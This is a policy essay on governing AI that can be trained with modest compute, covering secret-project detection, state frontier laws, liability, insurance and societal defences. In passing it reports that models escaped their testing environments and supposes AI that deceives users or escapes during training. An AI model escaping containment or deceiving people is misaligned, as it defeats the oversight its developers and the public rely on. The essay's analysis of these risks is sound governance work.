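Some people will break the rules openly. Scher points out that researchers who object to a ban might publish their results or organise meetings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Similar monitoring of AI research would catch protesters and careless academics, but it would be less useful against a group that wanted to keep its algorithm to itself.

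### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a project can reveal what satellites and bank records cannot. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees.

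At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. That is encouraging, because some people in a secret AI project might be frightened of what it was building. But between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

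The lists contain only famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, so they show what successful whistleblowers had to overcome but not how often people with similar knowledge stay silent. Most of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but the wrongdoing had typically gone on for about three years in cases where its full length was known. A group that trained an AI in six months could finish before anyone spoke up.

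Small projects also have fewer people who might talk. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 members, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. With three members, it is 6%. Three friends who share a conviction may also be less likely to talk than the employees of a large company.

Governments could make reporting safer and more rewarding. MIRI's draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, protect whistleblowers' families and require member states to offer them asylum. The usual model for financial rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI whistleblowers, because they may be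 giving up very well-paid careers.

A share of the penalty gives people a good incentive to report a rich company, but not an academic with a server, who could never pay a large fine, or a government, which would not fine itself. Fixed rewards would work better in those cases, though they would also attract more false or mistaken reports. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips and rewarded 47 people.

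### The watch on Chinese research

Hannas and colleagues have tested how much an outsider can learn about China's progress towards general AI from public sources alone. For their pilot system, described in 2022, they began with about 30 organisations and added Chinese speakers at conferences on general AI, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and people who had written relevant journal articles. Software then searched this database, large collections of academic papers and the news for keywords in Chinese and English, and alerted human analysts to matches. The choice of keywords was partly guesswork because, unlike weapons analysts, people tracking general AI have no agreed signs of progress to look for.

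The system's success was in detecting renewed work on general AI at Xiamen University. A 2017 survey had dropped the university from its list of places working on general AI after a well-known project there ended. Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021 and found a revived AI institute, a steady output of papers on general AI, and 93 papers co-written with researchers at the technology company Tencent. They did not find a major project under way, but concluded that the university was moving back towards one.

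The analysts missed a larger development in Wuhan. When they counted Chinese AI papers published in 2020, they were surprised to find a school at Wuhan University in second place nationally. It had been first in 2015. They had seen a clue earlier, when two scientists at another Wuhan university received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million for mapping and imaging the brain. Comparable grants averaged less than $120,000, but the analysts treated these two as outliers. They also overlooked the opening of a big AI computing centre in the city in May 2021.

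Wuhan was open about all of this. The analysts had the facts but missed their significance, which would be an even greater danger with brain-like AGI, where the important paper might describe a toy model of a few thousand neurons. They learned from the mistake. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) returned to the city in *Wuhan's AI Development* and reported that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), which runs the project, published a report in December 2025 on Chinese efforts to reach general AI through robots and drones.

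### Secret weapons programmes

Governments have a mixed record of finding secret nuclear and biological weapons, even though they have searched for decades with much larger budgets than any effort to find secret AI projects has had.

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites to check that no material was missing, but they did not look for hidden plants. According to Baker, the countries that negotiated the inspection rules may have assumed that national intelligence agencies would find those. The agencies found very few. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. At some of them Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Western analysts had not expected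 anyone to use it again. Similarly, an analyst looking for large language models might overlook a brain simulation.

**Biopreparat.** In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed such weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was set up, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

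American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. Two weeks before the 2003 invasion, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. The agencies were probably too ready to believe the worst because they had badly underestimated Iraq in 1991.

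Nuclear inspections improved after 1991. Many countries have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA visit almost any location. Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system, but few countries have tested it. Baker also cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None had a bomb while still a member, though North Korea built one after leaving the treaty.

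Making material for a bomb takes years, so an agency can find the programme late and still stop it, which explains much of this record. Someone with an efficient learning algorithm might need only months to train general AI.

### Why most alarms would be false

A search for a few secret projects among many harmless ones produces mostly false alarms, even if the test is accurate. Suppose 10,000 groups have the skills and equipment for a secret AI project, and five of them are running one. An agency uses a test that flags 90% of real projects and only 1% of innocent groups. It will flag four or five real projects and about 100 innocent groups, so only about 4% of the flagged groups are running a secret project.

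Investigators could then apply a second test to the flagged groups. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 80% of the groups flagged by both would be running secret projects. In practice the errors would often be related, because an innocent neuroscience laboratory with unusual software and a lot of computing might look suspicious on every test.

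More testing also means missing more real projects. The chance of catching all five is 59% after one test and 35% after two. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate some misses, because a country that hides one small plant still has much more to do before it has a weapon. If a single project could produce superintelligence, missing one of five might be as bad as missing them all.

Better tests would help, and so would a shorter list of suspects. With 1,000 candidate groups instead of 10,000, about 31% of those flagged would be running a secret project. A government can shorten the list if general AI needs scarce chips or rare skills, so the problem is much worse if training takes only modest compute.

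### Sharing secrets with other governments

An intelligence service that passes a report to a foreign partner normally controls who else may see it. If Britain gives a report to the United States, for example, American officials need British permission before they show it to Japan. This is called the originator control principle, or the third-party rule. Scher and colleagues note that the rule may even keep a report from the bodies that oversee the partner's intelligence service. The rule encourages sharing, because a service can pass on a secret without losing control of it.

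Withholding sources also makes mistakes harder to catch. Before the Iraq war, German intelligence gave the Americans summaries of what the informant Curveball said but largely kept American officers from questioning him. Several governments can come to believe the same claim without realising that they all got it from one source.

The IAEA shows how an international body can use national intelligence without running its own spies. Intelligence agencies voluntarily send it tips, satellite images and documents, and it sends inspectors to check. Baker considers these tips irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites. The agencies also benefit, because other countries are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's spies. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which they had heard about from member states. They found uranium particles at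 all three that Iran struggled to explain.

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty copies much of this. An Information Consolidation division would receive intelligence from member states and keep it confidential. No country would have to spy for the coalition, but Scher and colleagues expect all of them to look for secret projects out of concern for their own safety. Members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, and not to hide violations from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile treaties.

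Another clause could discourage tips that the treaty needs. The coalition's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If Japan learned from an informer about a secret project at a Chinese military institute and told the technical body, China would get the report too and might work out who the informer was. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, which would be hard to do while passing on everything they said. Japan would probably tell only the United States, as it might today.

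### Challenge inspections

Under Article X, a member that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The request goes to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the treaty.

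The council has to agree to an inspection by consensus, and Article X, as written, makes no exception for a member whose own territory is to be inspected. China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in America. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no country has ever requested one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and a country will look foolish or malicious if the inspection finds nothing.

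Article X also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changes the limit. In the earlier example, the agency's test flagged about 104 groups. If they were all in the same country, inspectors would need more than five years to visit them. The limit is reasonable for finding large hidden data centres, because there can't be many of them, but it is too low for checking small laboratories.

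Inspectors may or may not find evidence after 24 hours. Uranium leaves particles that a cloth can pick up years later, but a developer can copy software elsewhere and delete the original within minutes. Deleted files are sometimes recoverable, though, and researchers tend to keep notes. Scher therefore also proposes international search warrants that cover computers and documents as well as buildings, approved by an international judge whom the host country had already accepted. Investigators could then look for a project's records without first getting the two most powerful members to agree.

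### Acting without public proof

A government may be sure of a finding but unable to publish the evidence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but for years it released few details, partly to protect its sources. Russia denied the accusation, and NATO did not formally endorse the US finding until December 2018. An AI project that took months instead of years could be finished long before allies agreed that it existed.

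The least risky option is to raise the matter privately. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States privately confronted Soviet leaders in 1990, and British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The Soviet hosts concealed a good deal, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The procedure in MIRI's draft is quicker. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. This could work well if a private group ran the project and the host government also wanted to stop it, since the police could search the building. A government running the project itself could use the five days to prepare an answer.

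Article XII of the draft also lets governments act alone. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or about to do so, a government may use computer sabotage, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes. The article does not say who must find the evidence credible beforehand. The government would have to publish its reasons once security allowed, and the Executive Council would review the action. Events in Syria followed a similar order. Israel bombed the site in 2007, the United States published intelligence about it in 2008, and the IAEA reached its own conclusion in 2011.

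Force is much less suitable against a small AI project than against a reactor. A reactor takes years to rebuild, but a group whose computer has been destroyed can carry on with a copy of its files. The computer might also be in a flat in the middle of a city. And if the government attacked every group flagged by the test in the earlier example without checking further, it would hit about 22 innocent groups for every real project.

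Proving publicly that a secret AI project exists would be dangerous, because the most convincing proof would be the project's algorithm, and anyone who saw it could use it. The photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba that the United States showed the UN in 1962 posed no such risk, since nobody could use them to build a missile. Bomb designs pose a similar problem to algorithms. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2004, it handed over drawings of a warhead, which the IAEA sealed and sent to the United States for safekeeping. A few trusted experts could likewise examine an algorithm in a secure room and report their conclusion, but the rest of the world would have to take their word for it.

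A government that found the algorithm might not want to share it. In 1945 an American mission called Alsos tracked down German nuclear scientists, partly to learn what they knew and partly to keep them out of Soviet hands. The United States also secretly recruited German rocket engineers. An intelligence agency that discovered three people with a working general AI would have similar reasons to take over their project and tell nobody.

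## What can regulation and liability do once AI is in use?

Hospitals that use AI and companies that sell it are usually easy to find, unlike secret projects. Governments can regulate these organisations, and courts can make them pay for harm, however little compute their models took to train. Regulation and liability would therefore keep much of their effect if training came to need little compute. They would work least well on the developers this would add, who would be small groups with few assets and may also be anonymous or abroad.

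### The compute clauses in state laws

Three American laws regulate the most advanced models: the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Almost nothing in them would apply to a general AI trained with modest compute. Each law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model or started to. Each law also has a revenue test, but it only matters for developers who have already met the compute test. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

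Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly summarise the risks of using their models internally. A company with $10 billion in revenue would have none of these duties for a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP. In California and New York, the fines for hiding an incident apply only to large frontier developers.

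California's whistleblower protection is a partial exception. It covers safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any general-purpose model trained on broad data, including one trained with little compute, but only if their employer is a frontier developer.

In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A state department must also review the law's definitions every year, but only to keep them aimed at the frontier. That could mean raising the compute threshold as leading companies use more compute.

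New York's law originally covered some models made by distillation, as the National Law Review explained, so a small copy of a covered model could be covered too. The final definition leaves distillation out. The amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI, which would probably include a university laboratory's work simulating the cortex.

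A system trained below the threshold might still cross it later if it kept learning while in use and courts counted that learning as training. If each copy ran at 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 copies would together reach 10^26 operations in 12 days, while 16 copies would take about 200 years.

### Regulating companies

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather regulate the companies that develop advanced AI. Their paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) offers a sample law that covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards general AI. Regulators could then examine all of a covered company's risky activities, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI.

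One paper compares AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. AI products also change quickly, and their safety depends on how the company runs them.

Entity-based regulation has advantages if a large company discovers a more efficient algorithm. Suppose the company's best model invents a new design, and the company uses the design to train a second model with less than 10^26 FLOP. A compute-based law would have to specify whether the second model inherits the status of the first. An entity-based law would cover the company whatever it trains. Regulators could also require the company to guard the algorithm. Writing a list of dangerous algorithms into law would be harder, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the list itself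 might reveal secrets.

A company could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one.

Small developers are the bigger gap in coverage. Flourish, the start-up looking for the brain's core algorithm, could spend all of its $500 million in a year and reach only half the spending trigger. A lower trigger would cover Flourish, but one low enough to cover someone with a single gaming computer would also cover every hobbyist who buys one.

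Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They think the largest companies would still need it, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict rules on possessing or using powerful models might then seem necessary, but they think such rules would pose serious risks to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international cooperation.

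### Outside auditors

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

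An act of the Illinois General Assembly will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor can read unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the company, and can't be paid according to the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, which concern frontier models, so a small but dangerous model could fall outside the audit.

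A more ambitious plan would create a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that American stockbrokers must join. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. The organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

If one of the six companies found an efficient algorithm, auditors could be useful, provided the standards let them examine research as well as finished models. But three people with a rack of chips would have no reason to sign the accord or hire an auditor.

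### Capability-based triggers

A law could instead apply to any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks without help, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The executive order of June 2026 already uses this idea in its voluntary review, for which the director of the NSA selects models by their hacking abilities.

Regulators would have difficulty knowing which models to test. Epoch AI suggests combining compute figures with capability tests, but if models trained with little compute could also be dangerous, a regulator would need a basis other than compute for choosing which ones to test. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, hosts more than two million models, and a private group might never upload its own.

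Developers could test their own models and report the results, but a duty that begins when a developer finds a dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to look for one. A law could reduce this incentive by covering abilities that a careful developer would have found. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They would consider duties for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but want lawmakers to be cautious while experts still disagree about what those abilities are.

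### High-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the system. They cover hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The provider of such a system must assess its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must assign competent staff to oversee it.

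A company that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A firm selling hiring software therefore couldn't avoid these duties by building it on a free model trained on a gaming computer. The EU has postponed them until December 2027 or later.

Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers rules on domestic uses of AI broadly feasible but thinks regulating its development worldwide faces a verification problem. The distinction is useful here because hospitals and banks already have regulators who know where to find them, and that would still be true if general AI could be trained with modest compute.

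Rules on how AI is used can still be expensive and poorly targeted. HB 1709, a bill considered in Texas, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform uses an algorithm to choose who sees the ad.

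They also doubt that users could deal with the worst dangers. If training has produced an AI that deceives people, a hospital using it probably won't be able to tell. Someone who wants to make a pathogen is already planning a serious crime, so they won't comply with rules such as a requirement to file an impact assessment.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Liability law makes people pay for the harm they cause, so it doesn't need a list of dangerous uses. In a negligence case, the victim must show that a developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. A developer who skipped a $50,000 test that would have prevented $500 million in expected harm would look careless.

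The harm must also have been foreseeable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat the amount of training compute as one sign that it was. That would backfire with an efficient algorithm, because a developer could argue that nobody expected a catastrophe from a model trained on a gaming graphics card.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, but they have not established that training AI is one.

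Under product liability, the victim also doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Courts must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, which would matter for brain-like AGI.

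The directive has gaps. It compensates individuals but not businesses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable. In many countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The inventor of a new learning algorithm might be well placed to use this defence. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

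American state laws mostly leave liability unchanged. The New York State Senate's act gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would weaken liability. Frontier developers who published safety documents would be liable for critical harms only if they caused them intentionally or recklessly, and no longer for carelessness alone.

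### A developer who can't pay

Suppose a group with $1 million in assets has built a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. Even if the group is certain to lose in court, it can pay only the $1 million it has, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $10,000.

Suppose the group could halve the risk by spending $50,000 on testing. This would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the group's expected payment by only $5,000, so a group that cared only about money would skip it. A company with $100 billion in assets would face the full expected cost and have good reason to pay for the testing.

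A group with only $1 million would pay at most that much in damages, even if its AI were certain to cause a $1 billion loss. It might still go ahead if it expected to earn more than $1 million first. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Stricter liability rules don't help, because they make the group more likely to be found liable without increasing the amount it can pay. Prison can deter people who have no money, provided the police can find them.

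Victims could also sue a richer party. If a large company carelessly let a thief take its algorithm, victims might argue that the company had made the disaster possible. But courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. An earlier version of New York's act, from the New York State Senate, attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely".

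### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Even the largest companies couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe it had risked. Weil would hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

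Suppose the system in the example also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident that causes $500,000 in damage and reveals the same flaw. To charge the developer for the $1 billion in expected harm, a court would have to award $10 billion after that accident, because it has only a 10% chance of happening. A very rich company could pay this, so it would take the risk seriously beforehand. The small group would still lose at most $1 million. Its expected payment for both kinds of accident would rise from $60,000 to $110,000, which is about 0.01% of the expected harm.

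Such awards would also require a large change in American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In this example they would be 20,000 times the compensation.

Compulsory insurance would in effect ban dangerous projects by small developers. The insurer would pay any claims, but a fair premium for the group would be about $1 billion. The group could not afford that, so it could not legally run the system. A safer group would pay less, and an insurer with its own money at stake might check the group's work more carefully than an official would.

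Insurance would still face two practical problems. A $100 billion loss is close to what natural disasters cost all the world's insurers in a typical recent year, and some insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. American law covers nuclear plants through private insurance and an industry fund, worth about $16 billion in total, and generally limits the industry's liability to that sum. AI companies could set up a similar fund, but a small group would have to join it.

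The authorities can also enforce compulsory insurance only on people they can check. Police can look up a car's number plate to see whether its driver is insured, but nobody can tell from the street that someone is running uninsured general AI at home.

### Anonymous developers

Someone could publish an efficient algorithm or a trained system under a false name. Bitcoin's inventor did this in 2008 and 2009, and no one has conclusively established who it was, although the currency is now worth more than most companies. Victims can ask a court to order an internet provider to identify a user, but the order won't help if the user has hidden their connection well.

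The EU's directive is meant to give victims someone to sue. If nobody can identify a product's manufacturer, a distributor becomes liable unless it names its own supplier within a month. A free download may have no distributor in this sense. The directive also allows countries to set up compensation funds for people who can't recover anything from those responsible. Such funds would help victims but wouldn't deter the developer.

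Regulators and victims can still pursue a company that uses an anonymous system. A bank that let an unidentified model approve loans would be responsible for the results, and its insurer might refuse to cover it. These risks could keep such systems out of much of the legal economy, but they would have no effect on a user who was also anonymous.

### Foreign developers

The EU has leverage over foreign companies that want European customers because they could lose access to its market. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and it makes importers share responsibility. But a developer with no interest in the European market can ignore these rules.

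Fines can be hard to enforce abroad. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI about €90 million for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. The authorities have struggled to collect the money. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it.

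Private victims face similar obstacles. From 2009, American homeowners sued over Chinese-made plasterboard that gave off corrosive gases. Taishan Gypsum, one of the manufacturers, argued for years that American courts had no authority over it before agreeing in 2019 to pay $248 million. Taishan was a large company with a parent that did business internationally. A small AI group might have nothing outside its own country for a court to seize, and its government might refuse to help.

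### Harm before deployment

Most product rules apply once a company puts a product on the market. An AI that escaped from its developer's computer during training would not yet be a product under the EU's directive, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale. The Cato Institute mentions recent incidents in which models that companies were using internally escaped their testing environments.

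The California and New York laws require a developer to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, even if the developer never released the model. But neither law would cover a small model trained on cheap hardware.

Ordinary liability law can still apply to AI. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable without proof of personal carelessness, because someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land must pay for the damage if it escapes. A modern court could reason similarly about an AI, although British judges have since narrowed the rule and many American states have replaced it with their own rules.

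A court can act only after the harm has happened, and only if the legal system is still working. Weil's punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening first. If superintelligence followed the first impressive system as quickly as Byrnes expects, there might be no smaller accident.

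## What limits the harm if the technology spreads anyway?

A government can prepare for dangerous AI without stopping anyone from building it. It can pay for better software security, have DNA suppliers check their orders, and make sure engineers can run the power grid by hand. These measures work equally well whether an attacker's AI was trained in a data centre or on a gaming card, and they could prevent a lot of harm from misuse. But they take time to put in place, and a small group with a new algorithm might build dangerous AI without warning. The measures would also probably not be enough against a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare.

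### Access and performance effects

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) model what happens as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fall like this lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. It also lets each developer reach a higher level on the same budget, the performance effect. Since the richest developers benefit too, they tend to stay ahead and to be the first to discover dangerous abilities.

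For example, suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 on each new model, and a dollar buys ten times more effective training every year. A dangerous ability that at first costs $1 billion comes within the second developer's reach after two years and the third's after four. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 trillion at the start. In general,

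warning time in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people the critical period. The leading developer can use it to warn governments and build defences with its stronger model. Publishing the model's weights ends the period at once. The developer may also lose some of this time, because developers sometimes notice an ability only after many people have used the model. Some dangerous tools have never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and resembles tools that could help design bioweapons, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

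The leader stays ahead only if more compute keeps producing more useful ability. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spent a thousand times more on it today would gain almost nothing. Small developers catch up when performance nears such a ceiling. A rich company could still run more copies of its model for defence, but that might not help much against a biological attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

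### If a small group finds the algorithm first

The model also assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods, an assumption Heim and Pilz state more plainly in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. This is reasonable for published improvements to language models but wrong for a small group with a private algorithm. If that algorithm were 10,000 times more efficient, the developer with $100,000 could immediately match the one with $1 billion, and the four years of warning would disappear.

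In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a dilemma for a group that discovers how to train general AI with modest compute. If the group published its method, large companies could run it on far more chips and probably regain the lead, but thousands of other people would get it on the same day. Byrnes thinks this would leave no time to do anything. If the group kept the method secret, nobody else would know what to prepare for, which he thinks would rule out most kinds of AI-assisted resilience. He expects researchers to train such a system in perhaps a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s.

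The reader who expected early versions to need a very large cluster has some evidence for a slower transition. The reader estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player's. If general AI were similar and efficiency rose tenfold a year, a developer with fixed hardware would take about one and a half to two and a half years to cross that range. But a developer who started with one gaming card wouldn't have to wait, because 300 such cards are only about as fast as 49 H100s, which anyone can rent. The range provides a useful warning only if the first version already needs a big cluster, which it might if it is 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as the reader suggests.

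### Defences that don't require finding the attacker

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides preparation into avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the damage. Safeguards inside the models are not enough, partly because people can cheaply remove them from models with public weights, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out.

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code normally has to buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Pilz and colleagues suggest such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, because it can stop people who already know how to make a pathogen.

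Dangerous orders can get past DNA suppliers' screening. In 2023 a team at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with suppliers on a fix, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can avoid screening unless the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

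Other defences work against many kinds of attack. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would slow any airborne germ, whoever designed it. Manual controls similarly protect infrastructure. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by closing breakers by hand at the substations. A grid that only computers could operate would probably have stayed down longer.

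Imperfect defences against several steps of an attack can together make it much less likely to succeed. If a biological attack takes five steps and a group has a 70% chance of managing each, it succeeds 17% of the time. If defences cut each chance to 40%, it succeeds only 1% of the time. But AI that can be trained with modest compute would also increase the number of groups that could try. If 100 groups tried independently against these defences, the chance that at least one would succeed is still about 64%.

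The strongest AI models can help by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models do. Companies may have little commercial reason to do this work, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments pay for it. Defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval, which brings risks.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. If a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment, one of the flaws could cause PHP to leave unfinished data behind and later treat it as valid.

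The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay. A developer saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, and every possible repair had drawbacks. The small security team made decisions by consensus and worked on the flaw only intermittently. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did.

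The repair took another 71 days, even though the foundation's security staff made it their top priority. Details leaked two days before the planned release, and by then someone had already tried to use the flaws. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out.

The damage seems to have been small at first. In the second week, the security analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no real breaches. The published attack programs didn't seem to work, and two security firms that had working ones kept them private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reached a similar conclusion in late October. But the October fix left a gap, and on 19 November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws,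 including one that came from that gap, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

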